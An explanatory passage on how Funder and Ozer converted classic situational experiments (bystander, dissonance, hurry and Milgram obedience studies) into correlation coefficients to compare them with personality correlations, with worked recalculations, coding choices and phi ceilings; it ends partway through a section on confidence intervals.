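# Effect sizes of classic situational experiments compared with personality correlations, and how to make the same comparison for AI models

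## Why situational experiments and personality studies were hard to compare

In the person–situation debate, which peaked in the 1970s and early 1980s, psychologists disagreed over whether people's behavior is better explained by lasting traits, such as sociability or honesty, or by their circumstances. Situationism is the view that circumstances explain behavior much better than stable traits do. Its defenders could cite famous experiments in which a modest change of circumstances altered what many people did, and many studies in which personality questionnaires predicted behavior rather poorly. In 1983, personality psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several of these experiments into correlation coefficients, the unit personality researchers used to report their own results. Their method also applies to tests of AI models, where an evaluator can change the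 scenario or swap the model and compare how much each change affects behavior.

The arithmetic for converting between the two kinds of results is simple, and psychologists had known it for decades. Situational experimenters and personality researchers still reported their results in different units, in large part because of how the field had divided itself.

### Two disciplines, two kinds of number

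In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, a presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) described a split between experimental and correlational psychology. Experimenters change the conditions and observe the effects, while correlational psychologists study existing differences between people. Experimenters treated differences between people in the same condition as "error variance" and tried to reduce them, for instance by drawing subjects from a narrow subculture. Correlational psychologists wanted every subject under identical conditions, because any variation in treatment obscured the correlations they were studying. A student could earn a doctorate in one discipline with almost no training in the other. Cronbach also cited a survey in which psychologists rated historic contributors to the field, and esteem for the experimenters correlated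 −.80 with esteem for those who used correlational methods.

Experimenters reported the average for each group, or the percentage in each group who did the thing being studied, and a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Cronbach wrote that "inference replaced estimation." Personality researchers reported a correlation coefficient. A reader who wanted to know whether a sociable temperament or a friendly host does more to make people talk at a party would have found a correlation in one journal and two means with a significance level in another.

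### Four ways to state the size of an effect

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to +1. For example, five people might score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a sociability questionnaire and go to 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 parties, respectively, in the following month. Both averages are 3. To calculate r, we multiply each person's distance from the average score by their distance from the average number of parties, and add up the products to get 3. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, √(10 × 10) = 10, which gives r = .30. On average, each extra standard deviation of sociability goes with .30 of a standard deviation more parties. The relation is loose enough that the least sociable person goes to more parties than two of the others.

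Many experiments record only whether a person did something or not. For these there is phi, which is r computed on two yes-or-no variables. Imagine that a library sends a reminder to 50 borrowers and nothing to another 50, and that 30 of the reminded borrowers return their books on time against 20 of the rest. With the four cells of the two-by-two table labeled a = 30, b = 20 (reminded: on time, late) and c = 20, d = 30 (not reminded: on time, late), the formula is

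phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (900 − 400) / 2,500 = .20.

In a symmetrical table like this one, phi equals the difference between the two rates, 60 percent minus 40 percent. Phi generally does not equal that difference when the groups are unequal in size or the behavior is rare or nearly universal.

When an experiment's outcome is a score, the usual measure of effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups). Means of 6 and 5 with a pooled standard deviation of 2 give d = 0.5. Funder and Ozer (2019) note in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that d and the correlation r convert into each other algebraically. Experiments and personality studies could therefore be put on the same scale. For two large groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of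 0.5 is equivalent to an r of about .24.

Variance explained is the square of r, usually quoted as a percentage. Guessing the average of 3 parties for each of the five people above gives a mean squared error of 2. Predicting from their sociability scores with the best-fitting straight line lowers the error to 1.82. This is a 9 percent reduction, which matches the square of r (.30 squared is .09). Critics of trait research liked to quote the squared figure, but Funder and Ozer consider it a misleading guide to the size of an effect.

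### What a p-value mixes together

The significance tests that experimenters reported do not belong on this list. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one in hand if there were no relationship at all in the population. It depends, as Crump Lab's *Inferential Statistics* explains, on two things at once: how strong the relationship in the sample is, and how many subjects the sample contains. Keep the library's return rates at 60 and 40 percent and change only the number of borrowers:

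| Borrowers | On time, reminded | On time, not reminded | phi | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 of 25 | 10 of 25 | .20 | .16 |
| 100 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | .20 | .046 |
| 1,000 | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | .20 | below .000000001 |

The reminder works equally well in all three rows. But by the usual standard of p < .05, its effect is not significant in the smallest study, barely significant in the middle one, and highly significant in the largest.

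Funder and Ozer also make the converse point that, for a given number of subjects, a threshold for p is also a threshold for r. The table of critical values in Open Textbooks' *Testing Pearson's r* (2016) gives the smallest r that reaches two-tailed significance as .444 for 20 subjects, .254 for 60 and .197 for 100. (Funder and Ozer mistakenly print .304 for 60 subjects; UConn's *r Critical Value Table* gives that value for 42.) So an experimenter who reports exactly p = .05 with 60 people has found an r of about .25. If the experimenter reports only "p < .05", r was at least that large, but readers can't tell whether it was .26 or .60. With 20 people, even a correlation of .40 would have counted as no finding.

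Some experimenters do not mind this. Funder and Ozer quote an unnamed prominent social psychologist as saying, about testing theories, "I am worried about the direction of the effect, not the size." This is reasonable if the theory predicts only a direction, for example that people process information less carefully in a good mood than in a bad one. But the claim that situations matter more than traits is about size, so the direction of an effect is not enough to test it.

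### The personality coefficient

Personality researchers had been reporting effect sizes all along, which left them open to criticism. In 1968 Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review of what trait measures had predicted. He proposed the phrase "personality coefficient" for "the correlation between .20 and .30" that investigators kept finding when they related a trait inferred from a questionnaire to almost any outside criterion other than another questionnaire (reprinted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Elsewhere in the book he wrote that such a coefficient "accounts for less than 10 percent of the relevant variance" (quoted by Funder and Ozer). The 10 percent is .30 squared, rounded up.

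Researchers had found disappointing numbers of this kind before. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb measured extraversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp. He used daily records of behavior, such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. The average correlation between behavior in different situations was about .14, with no questionnaire involved. Newcomb was shocked and eventually switched to social psychology.

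The passage that named the personality coefficient gives .20 to .30 as a range of typical results. In the debate that followed, people came to treat .30 as the highest correlation they could hope for from a trait measure. The social psychologist Richard Nisbett raised that limit to .40 in 1980. Funder's accounts differ a little on what the new figure covered. Funder (2009) presents it as a revision of Mischel's upper limit, whereas Funder (2001), a review of the field titled *Personality*, cites Nisbett as granting that people's behavior in one situation correlates about .40 with their behavior in another. Either way, the concession looked small when the correlations were squared, since it raised the variance explained by traits from 9 percent to 16 percent.

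Mischel's conclusion was narrower than the one many readers took away. Cervone, Shoda and Downey (2007), in *Construing Persons in Context*, argue that the 1968 book never denied that people have enduring qualities. They read it as a criticism of the research methods of the time, especially the practice of averaging a person's behavior across situations and treating the variation as error. They were introducing a volume that grew out of a conference in Mischel's honor, so they are sympathetic to him, but the pages they cite support their reading. Mischel later called the ensuing debate "zero-sum" because the more the person was thought to matter, the less the situation was, and he believed both sides had missed the point.

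### From weak traits to strong situations

The zero-sum assumption does most of the work in the situationist argument. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of Funder's textbook, lays the argument out in three parts. There is a low upper limit on how well any measure of personality can predict what a person will do. Therefore situations are more important than traits. Therefore personality assessment is a waste of time, and ordinary people who see stable characters all around them are making a mistake, the so-called fundamental attribution error. With the numbers put in, the passage from weak traits to strong situations runs as follows:

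1. A measure of a trait correlates with behavior at .40 at most.
2. A correlation of .40 explains 16 percent of the variance in behavior.
3. So traits leave at least 84 percent of the variance unexplained.
4. Whatever traits leave unexplained, situations explain.
5. So situations explain behavior much better than traits do.

People still argue from the low correlations. Romero (2025) examines an "Argument from Effect Sizes" in the work of the philosopher John Doris. The argument starts from the observation that personality variables typically correlate with behavior at .3 or less.

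Even if the first two lines are true, the third does not follow, because it moves from one trait to all of them. Suppose a behavior depends equally on six independent traits and on nothing else. Each trait then explains a sixth of the variance, about 17 percent, and correlates with the behavior at √(1/6), or .41. An investigator who measured only one of the traits would find a correlation almost exactly at Nisbett's ceiling and, by subtraction, would attribute the other five sixths of the variance to situations, which have no influence in this example. The example is artificial, but Funder cites Ahadi and Diener for the claim that correlations of about this size are the most one could expect if a behavior has several determinants.

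When a personality measure explains 16 percent of the variance in a behavior, Funder calls it illegitimate to assign the remaining 84 percent to the situation by default, since one could just as plausibly assign it to personality variables that nobody had measured. Some of it will also be measurement error, particularly when the behavior is a single act. Even if all of it did belong to situations, we still would not know which feature of which situation was responsible.

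In a correlational study, it is odd to attribute to the situation whatever variance personality does not explain. As Cronbach described it, such a study tries to treat every subject alike. To the extent that it succeeds, everyone is in the same situation, so the situation cannot account for the differences between them. By the same reasoning, if an experiment's manipulation correlated .30 with behavior, a trait theorist could attribute the remaining 91 percent of the variance to personality.

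The situationists' experiments were better evidence than subtraction because they showed directly that changing the circumstances changed what people did. But a large shift in average behavior is compatible with traits of any strength. If each of the five party-goers went to two more parties in December than before, the average would rise from 3 to 5, but the correlation with sociability would still be .30 because everyone would have moved by the same amount. Funder notes that, unless behavior hits a floor or a ceiling, the size of a mean difference between two situations has no implications for how consistently people differ from one another across them. So the experiments could not show that traits were weak. They could at most show that situational effects were larger than trait effects, and only if someone measured the situational effects.

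Some psychologists did try to measure the effects of persons and situations, and Mischel recalls battles throughout the 1970s over which accounts for more of the variance. But Funder and Ozer observe that the social psychology literature was full of references to "large" and even "surprisingly large" effects, usually without a number. Reporting results as percentages may well have made the experiments' effects look larger. If a library reminder raised the return rate from 40 to 60 percent, for example, it would seem to work fairly well. Yet the same result written as a correlation is .20, at the bottom of the range that Mischel had cited as evidence that traits predict little.

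In 1983, Funder and Ozer therefore asked whether the effects in classic situational experiments, when converted to r from the published results, were larger than the .40 that critics of personality research had dismissed as too small to matter.

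## Converting the classic experiments into correlations, step by step

The situational effects were about as large as the .40 ceiling for personality correlations. Ignoring signs, the five coefficients that Funder and Ozer calculated ran from .36 to .42, and only one was above .40. The third column below gives the coefficients as listed in Funder's textbook for W. W. Norton. The last column gives the coefficients recalculated with figures from the original experiments.

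| What the experimenters varied | Behavior | Published r | Repeated calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling a lie | Attitude change | −.36 | −.34 |
| Hurry | Helping | −.39 | −.37 or −.42 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 | .29 |
| Proximity of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 | .40 or .43 |

A minus sign means that people showed less of the behavior as the situational variable increased. For example, people helped less when they were in more of a hurry. The sign is unrelated to the size of the effect.

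In 2019, Funder and Ozer wrote that they had simply computed each r from the reported findings. Neither that article nor the textbook shows the calculations, so it is unclear which outcome they used for each experiment and how they numbered the conditions when there were more than two. The bystander coefficient is easy to reproduce. The payment and hurry coefficients come out within a few hundredths of the published values, but the two obedience coefficients do not match the figures that people usually quote from those experiments.

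### From a published result to r

Calculating the correlation, r, requires two numbers for each person, one for the condition they were in and one for what they did. Most of these experiments recorded several outcomes, such as whether a person helped, how quickly and how much, so the first step is to choose one. A yes-or-no outcome becomes 1 or 0, and a rating stays as it is. If there are only two conditions, any two different numbers can stand for them, because changing a scale's units or starting point does not change the size of r. With three or more, the gaps between the numbers matter, since r measures how closely the results follow a straight line.

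After that, the arithmetic is the same as it was for the five party-goers:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the number for a person's condition, y is the person's outcome, a bar means the average, and Σ means the sum, both taken over everyone in the experiment.

If the outcome is yes or no, the counts in each condition are enough to calculate r, because everyone who helped in a given condition has the same x and the same y. If the outcome is a rating, calculating r also requires knowing how much the ratings varied within each condition. Older papers often left this out, but the test statistics they printed depend on it, so r can be calculated from those statistics.

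| Published result | Conversion |
|---|---|
| t-test of two groups | r = t / √(t² + df) |
| F-test of two groups | r = √(F / (F + df)) |
| F-test of k groups | eta = √((k − 1)F / ((k − 1)F + df)) |
| Chi-square, two groups, yes-or-no outcome | phi = √(χ² / N) |
| Chi-square, k groups, yes-or-no outcome | eta = √(χ² / N) |

N is the number of people, and df, the degrees of freedom, is N minus the number of groups. The F conversions are for experiments that vary only one thing. Eta is the counterpart of r for a variable with several unordered groups. It reflects any differences between the groups, whether or not they follow a straight line, so it has no sign and is never smaller than the absolute value of r from the same data. F and chi-square also have no sign, but with two groups, one can recover the sign of r by checking which group scored higher.

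### Bystanders and helping

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are less likely to help when they believe others could help. A student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom, supposedly with other students, about the personal problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned being prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he stammered, asked for help, choked and fell silent. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

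Each student believed that the discussion group had two people (the student and the victim), three people, or six. The victim's voice cut out about two minutes after he began to speak. By then, 85 percent of the 13 students in groups of two had gone to report the emergency, compared with 62 percent of the 26 in groups of three and 31 percent of the 13 in groups of six.

With groups this small, only one set of whole numbers fits the percentages: 11 of 13, 16 of 26 and 4 of 13. These counts also give a chi-square of 7.91, the value that Darley and Latané printed. The obvious number to assign to each condition is the size of the group, which averages 3.5 over the 52 students. (Counting the other bystanders instead, as 0, 1 and 4, gives the same r.)

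| Group size (x) | Students | Helped | x − 3.5 | Students × (x − 3.5)² | Helped × (x − 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 11 | −1.5 | 29.25 | −16.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 | −0.5 | 6.5 | −8 |
| 6 | 13 | 4 | 2.5 | 81.25 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | 31 | | 117 | −14.5 |

The last total, −14.5, is the top line of the formula. (Only the helpers contribute to it, because y is 0 for everyone else. Subtracting the average of y would make no difference, as the distances of x from its own average add up to zero.) The 117 is the sum of squares for group size. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum of squares is the number of people who did it times the number who didn't, divided by the total. Here that is 31 × 21 / 52 = 12.52. So

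r = −14.5 / √(117 × 12.52) = −14.5 / 38.27 = −.38,

which is the published coefficient.

The slope of the best-fitting line is −14.5/117 = −.12, so the helping rate falls by about 12 percentage points, on average, with each additional person in the group. The line predicts helping rates of 78, 66 and 29 percent, close to the actual 85, 62 and 31, so assuming a straight line loses little. Eta, which doesn't assume a straight line, is √(7.91/52) = .39.

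The correlation is only .38, even though the share of students who helped fell from 85 to 31 percent, because r depends on how well group size predicts what each student did. Half of the students were in the middle group, where 16 helped and 10 did not. Even at the extremes, two of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener had not reported the seizure by the time the voice cut out, while four of the 13 in the largest groups had. If we drop the middle group, the correlation rises to .54.

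The students also completed scales of authoritarianism, social responsibility and other traits. Of 16 measures of individual differences, only the size of the community where the student had grown up correlated significantly with speed of helping (r = −.26). In this experiment, then, the number of bystanders predicted speed of helping better than any of the personality scales did, and situationists could reasonably cite that as evidence for their view.

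### Payment and attitude change

Cognitive dissonance is the state of holding two conflicting beliefs, such as "this task is dull" and "I told someone it was fun". According to the theory, people reduce the dissonance by changing their opinion to match what they said. A good reason for having said it, such as a large payment, makes the dissonance smaller. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, therefore predicted that people paid more to say something they did not believe would change their opinion less.

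Male students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately boring tasks. They loaded spools onto a tray and emptied it, then turned 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant was unavailable and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Students in a control group told the next participant nothing. Later, an interviewer who didn't know the students' conditions asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average was +1.35 in the $1 group, −.05 in the $20 group and −.45 in the control group, with 20 students in each.

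To measure the effect of the incentive, one compares the two paid groups. The control group differs from them in more than the amount of money, because its members did not have to lie. Festinger and Carlsmith reported t = 2.22 for this comparison. They did not state the degrees of freedom, but two groups of 20 give 20 + 20 − 2 = 38. Then

r = 2.22 / √(2.22² + 38) = 2.22 / 6.55 = .34,

with a minus sign, because the students who received more money gave lower ratings.

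The formula works because t compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them. The average over both groups is .65, and each group's average is .70 away from it. The variation between groups, as a sum of squares over the 40 students, is therefore 40 × .70² = 19.6. A t of 2.22 implies that the sum of squares within the groups is about 151. The difference between the groups accounts for 19.6 out of a total of roughly 171, or 11.5 percent, and the correlation is the square root of .115, which is .34.

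This is close to the published −.36, but rounding can't explain the gap. With 38 degrees of freedom, t would have to be at least 2.34 for r to round to .36. Comparing the $1 group with the control group doesn't give .36 either, because the t of 2.48 for that comparison converts to .37. It is unclear how Funder and Ozer arrived at their figure, but the difference is too small to affect their argument.

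The choice of outcome matters more. The interviewer also asked whether the student would like to take part in a similar experiment, whether this one had scientific importance, and how much he had learned from it. For the same two groups, the t-values that Festinger and Carlsmith report convert to correlations of .23 for taking part again and .28 for scientific importance. On learning, no two conditions differed by more than the equivalent of a .08 correlation. Festinger and Carlsmith considered enjoyment the most important question because the students had lied about it, and they included the learning question because they expected it to show no difference. Using enjoyment is therefore reasonable, but the published coefficient describes the outcome on which the theory predicted the clearest effect.

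It also describes only the students who went along with the procedure. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 of the original 71, seven from the $1 condition and four from the $20 condition. Most of the 11 were suspicious of the payment, refused it, or told the next participant the truth.

### Hurry and helping

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to record it. Before the walk, an assistant told some students that they were already late, some that the people next door were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. Help was offered by 10 percent of the students who were told they were late, 45 percent of those who were told the people next door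 were ready, and 63 percent of those who were told they had time to spare. These figures include indirect help, such as telling someone in the next building about the man.

The percentages and average helping scores fit groups of 10, 22 and 8 students. (The middle group was so large because of a mistake in assigning students to conditions.) That makes 1, 10 and 5 helpers. Hurry has no natural unit, so the simplest choice is to number the conditions 1, 2 and 3 from least to most hurried. The same calculation as before then gives

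r = −4.8 / √(17.9 × 9.6) = −.37.

Darley and Batson had already reported this correlation. They also scored each student's helping from 0, for not noticing that the man might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere. On this scale, the correlation with hurry was −.42. Funder and Ozer's published −.39 lies between the two correlations, so they may have averaged them, but their later accounts do not confirm this.

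Unlike most experimenters, Darley and Batson reported correlations, because they had also measured personality and wanted to compare its effect with that of the situation. Their questionnaires distinguished three kinds of religiosity: religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a quest for meaning. These correlated −.03, .06 and −.03 with whether a student helped, while hurry was much more strongly correlated with helping. Their experiment, one of the classics in the 1983 article, had therefore put situational and personality effects on the same scale a decade earlier.

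The experiment had a second situational variable, which is absent from the list of five coefficients. About half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a robbery victim whom two religious officials have passed by. The rest were going to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. Of the students assigned the parable, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of the others, which is a correlation of .25. With 40 people, this was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson concluded that the topic of the talk did not significantly affect helping. Yet .25 is in the middle of the range that Mischel called the personality coefficient. The five published coefficients would look less impressive as a group if they included this weaker effect.

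### Obedience

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first of the obedience experiments. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly severe electric shocks to another person as part of a supposed study of learning. The victim was working with the experimenter and received no shocks. The shock generator had 30 switches, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier.

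This 65 percent result is probably the best-known number in social psychology, but it can't be converted into a correlation. Everyone was in the same condition, so there is no second variable to correlate with obedience. The result was surprising because people had expected far less obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that in the version of the experiment with 62.5 percent obedience, the rate was 500 times what psychiatrists had estimated after reading the procedure. But the gap between a result and a forecast doesn't measure how much difference the situation made. To measure that, we have to compare versions of the experiment that differ in some aspect of the situation.

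Milgram ran 23 versions, usually with 40 participants each. In four of them he moved the victim progressively closer. The counts come from Haslam and colleagues:

| Position of the victim | Isolation (x) | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 3 | 26 of 40 |
| Next room, audible protests | 2 | 25 of 40 |
| Same room | 1 | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds victim's hand to the shock plate | 0 | 12 of 40 |

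Numbering the conditions in equal steps gives r = 25.5 / √(200 × 39.99) = .29, well below the published .42. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a phi of .35, which is still too low.

For the proximity of the authority figure, the relevant version is one in which the experimenter was called away and told the participant to carry on alone. Only 9 of 40 then continued to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the standard version in which he stayed in the room. This gives

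phi = (25 × 31 − 15 × 9) / √(40 × 40 × 34 × 46) = 640 / 1,582 = .40.

In a later version with the experimenter present, the victim also mentioned heart trouble, and 26 participants obeyed. Using this version as the baseline raises the phi calculated from the counts to .43, which is larger than the published .36.

A different choice of outcome might explain both discrepancies. Milgram's main outcome was the maximum shock a participant was willing to give, on a 30-step scale. Counting only who obeyed to the end treats someone who refused at the victim's first serious protest the same as someone who stopped one switch short of the maximum. Funder and Ozer may have used the graded scale, but their later accounts do not specify the outcome or the conditions. Without the full calculation, it is safer to treat .42 and .36 as approximate.

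Even a full derivation would not explain why these two changes should represent the effect of the situation on obedience. Haslam and colleagues also compiled counts for other versions, which can be compared in the same way with the standard version, in which 25 of 40 participants obeyed. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed, which gives a correlation of .15. (In that version the victim also mentioned heart trouble.) When two actors posing as participants defied the experimenter, 4 of 40 obeyed, for a correlation of .55. When the experimenter gave no orders about the shock level and let participants choose it, 1 of 40 went to the maximum. The correlation in that case is .64, which is arguably the effect of the orders themselves.

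Funder and Ozer's published values are toward the middle of the range for Milgram's series. A situationist could fairly object that their list leaves out the strongest manipulations, but it leaves out weak ones too.

### What Funder and Ozer concluded

Many critics of personality research believed both that a correlation of .40 was too small to matter and that the classic experiments had shown situations to be powerful. The conversion made it hard to hold both beliefs while judging traits and situations by the same standard. Squaring the five coefficients gives between 13 and 18 percent of the variance, close to the 16 percent explained by a trait correlation of .40.

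Some writers at the time resolved the conflict by concluding from the calculations that the classic experiments had "only" found small effects too, or even that "situations aren't important either". Funder and Ozer regard this as a misinterpretation. They considered the experiments classics that every student of social psychology should learn about, and they say that nobody at the time doubted the importance of the effects. They thought it worth knowing that these effects were about as large as the supposed upper limit for personality. Funder likewise writes in the W. W. Norton textbook that the effects of persons and situations are much closer in size than many people had assumed.

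The arithmetic alone cannot determine which belief to give up. Someone who had never been impressed by the obedience and bystander experiments could accept all five coefficients and still call .40 small. The argument is strongest against situationists, because they had been citing these experiments as proof of the power of the situation.

It also doesn't require ranking people above situations. In a randomized experiment, a trait and a manipulation that each correlated .40 with the same behavior would together explain 32 percent of the variance if their effects were additive.

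However, neither of the two helping studies found a trait effect that large. Their personality scales predicted helping poorly or not at all. The 1983 comparison was therefore between the best-known situational effects and a .40 ceiling for personality that critics had drawn from other studies of other behaviors.

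## How coding choices, small samples and replications change the numbers

Each of the five experiments can produce more than one r, because converting a result to r requires choosing an outcome, deciding which groups to compare and assigning numbers to the conditions. The table below shows each coefficient recalculated under several reasonable choices. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the result in a sample of that size.

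| Effect (published r) | Choice | People | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (−.36) | $1 and $20 groups | 40 | −.34 | −.59 to −.03 |
| | Unpaid group added as $0 | 60 | −.09 | −.34 to .17 |
| | The same three groups, numbered 1 to 3 | 60 | .07 | −.19 to .32 |
| Hurry (−.39) | Helped or not | 40 | −.37 | −.61 to −.07 |
| | Graded helping | 40 | −.42 | −.65 to −.12 |
| | Late group against the other two combined | 40 | −.35 | −.60 to −.05 |
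| | Most and least hurried only | 18 | −.55 | −.81 to −.12 |
| Bystanders (−.38) | Helped or not, all groups | 52 | −.38 | −.59 to −.12 |
| | Speed of helping, all groups | 52 | −.49 | −.67 to −.25 |
| | Groups of two and six only | 26 | −.54 | −.77 to −.20 |
| | Groups of two and three only | 39 | −.24 | −.51 to .09 |
| Isolation of victim (.42) | Full obedience, four distances | 160 | .29 | .14 to .42 |
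| | Farthest and nearest only | 80 | .35 | .14 to .53 |
| Proximity of authority (.36) | Standard version, experimenter present or away | 80 | .40 | .20 to .57 |
| | Heart-trouble version as the baseline | 80 | .43 | .23 to .59 |
| | Standard version against recorded instructions | 80 | .25 | .03 to .45 |
| | Three versions with him present, two with him away | 200 | .29 | .15 to .41 |

Ignoring signs, r ranges from .07 to .55. Payment is the only effect whose sign changes.

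### Scoring the outcome

The effect of isolating the victim is .29 when the outcome is full obedience, but the published figure is .42. A likely reason is that the published figure used the graded outcome Milgram recorded, the highest shock each person would give. Wrong counts are unlikely to explain the difference, since Haslam and colleagues checked the obedience rate in each version against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

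Two of the other experiments have both a yes-or-no outcome and a graded one, and the graded outcome gives the larger correlation in both. Darley and Latané turned each student's response time into a speed score, which reduced the weight of differences among the slowest students. The average speed was .87 in groups of two, .72 in groups of three and .51 in groups of six. Their F of 8.09 converts to an eta of .50, and a straight line through the three averages gives an r of −.49, compared with −.38 for the yes-or-no outcome. The gap is smaller in the hurry experiment, where the correlation is −.42 for the graded outcome and −.37 for the yes-or-no one.

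This is expected because a yes-or-no outcome discards information. Splitting a normally distributed score into "above average" and "below average" typically reduces its correlations to about 80 percent of their original size. Undoing that loss would raise the .29 for isolation to about .36, so a graded measure would have to add more than usual to reach .42. For the authority figure, a graded measure would have to lower the value, since full obedience gives .40 or .43 and the published value is .36. That could happen if, for example, the people who disobeyed an absent experimenter mostly stopped near the top of the scale. The average shock would then differ less between the two versions than the share of people who finished. A graded shock measure may therefore account for both published values, but no single correction converts the yes-or-no values into the published ones.

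The graded measure is not clearly better here either. Haslam and colleagues scored obedience as yes or no partly because the highest voltages participants reached were distributed so irregularly that treating them as a continuous score would cause statistical problems.

Even a yes-or-no outcome can depend on a coding choice, such as the deadline for responding. About 45 seconds into the seizure, roughly half of the students who thought they were the only listener had responded, and nobody in the six-person groups had. By the end of the victim's speech, the rates were 85 and 31 percent. When the experimenter ended the session after six minutes, they were 100 and 62 percent. Comparing these two groups at the three deadlines gives correlations of about .58, .54 and .49. The size of the bystander effect depends a little on the deadline, but much more on which groups we compare.

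### Choosing and numbering the conditions

Dropping the middle group strengthens the bystander correlation to −.54, even though each additional person still lowers the helping rate by about the same amount (13 percentage points instead of 12). The correlation strengthens because the standard deviation of group size rises from 1.5 to 2, and r is the slope multiplied by that standard deviation and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If Darley and Latané had run only groups of two and three, the correlation would have been −.24, the size of a typical personality coefficient.

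An experimental r therefore depends partly on how far apart the experimenter set the conditions. Personality researchers can also get a larger r by selecting extremes. Comparing only the most and least sociable people in a college would produce a larger correlation between sociability and party-going than studying everyone. But personality studies usually don't select people for extreme scores, whereas an experimenter has to choose how many bystanders or how much hurry to include, often with no natural population of situations to sample from.

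In the payment experiment, if we code the unpaid control group as an incentive of $0, average enjoyment rises steeply from $0 to $1 and falls most of the way back by $20, and a straight line can't follow that pattern. The published t-values aren't enough to calculate exactly how much the ratings varied within each group, but they put r between −.08 and −.10. If we number the three groups 1, 2 and 3 instead of using dollars, r becomes slightly positive, about .07. Eta is between .30 and .39.

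Neither three-group correlation is a good estimate of the incentive effect, because the unpaid students did not have to lie. The exercise mainly shows the risk of computing a correlation across every condition in a paper without first checking what the conditions have in common.

For the effect of the authority figure's presence, the main choice is which version to use as the baseline. Milgram ran the heart-trouble version twice with the same procedure but different actors as the experimenter and the victim. With the first pair of actors, 26 of 40 people obeyed to the end, and with the second pair, 20 of 40 did. That difference is a correlation of .15, as large as the effect of moving from Yale to the office in Bridgeport. Milgram also ran two versions in which the experimenter left. In one, 9 of 40 people obeyed, and in the other, where he left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did. The correlation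 ranges from .13 to .43 depending on which versions we pair. If we combine the standard version with both heart-trouble versions and compare them with both versions in which he left, the correlation is .29.

We can also use the whole series instead of picking pairs. Haslam and colleagues give counts for 21 versions in which obedience meant continuing to the last switch. Treating the version as a variable with 21 unordered groups gives an eta of .48, or 23 percent of the variance. Chance alone would produce about 3 percent with this many groups. So most of the variation in obedience was between people in the same version, even though the series included versions with defiant peers and one with no orders.

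### The ceiling on phi

Phi can reach 1 only if the two variables split people in the same proportions. Suppose that an experimenter puts 100 people in each of two groups and that 20 of the 200, or 10 percent, do the thing being studied. The manipulation has the strongest possible effect if all 20 are in one group. Then

phi = (20 × 100 − 80 × 0) / √(100 × 100 × 20 × 180) = 2,000 / 6,000 = .33.

Nobody in the other group acted, so the manipulation was necessary for the behavior, yet the correlation is no higher than one that critics of personality research called small. When the two groups are equal in size and p, the share of all participants who acted, is at most one half, the correlation (phi) cannot exceed √(p / (1 − p)). If more than half acted, the same limit applies with p as the share who did not act.

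Trait questionnaires have a different ceiling. The last column below shows it, assuming the trait is normally distributed and predicts perfectly, so that everyone above some score acts and nobody below it does.

| Base rate | Highest r, two equal groups | Highest r, normally distributed trait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | .80 |
| 30% | .65 | .76 |
| 10% | .33 | .58 |
| 5% | .23 | .47 |
| 1% | .10 | .27 |

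The highest possible correlation with a behavior is larger for a two-group experiment than for a questionnaire when about half of people act, but smaller when the behavior is rare. Comparing a situational r for a rare behavior with a trait r for a common one is therefore biased against the situation, even though both are on the same scale.

Base rates in the classic experiments were mostly between 40 and 60 percent, so this limit matters little for the five coefficients. It matters more for the strongest manipulation in Milgram's series, the removal of the experimenter's orders. Only 26 of the 80 people obeyed, so phi could not have exceeded .69, and the observed value of .64 was close to that maximum.

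Having more than two groups can also reduce the largest possible correlation. In the bystander experiment, 31 of the 52 students helped. Even if those 31 had been all 13 students in the two-person groups and 18 of the 26 in the three-person groups, with none in the largest groups, the correlation between helping and group size would have been only −.74.

One remedy is to divide phi by its maximum. The result shows how close an effect came to the limit, but not how rare the behavior was. An effect that raises a behavior from 0 to 2 percent would score 1, the highest possible value. Reporting the two rates alongside phi is simpler and keeps all the information.

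### How precise the coefficients are

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for r is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a quantity whose sampling error is nearly normal and depends only on the number of people:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(N − 3).

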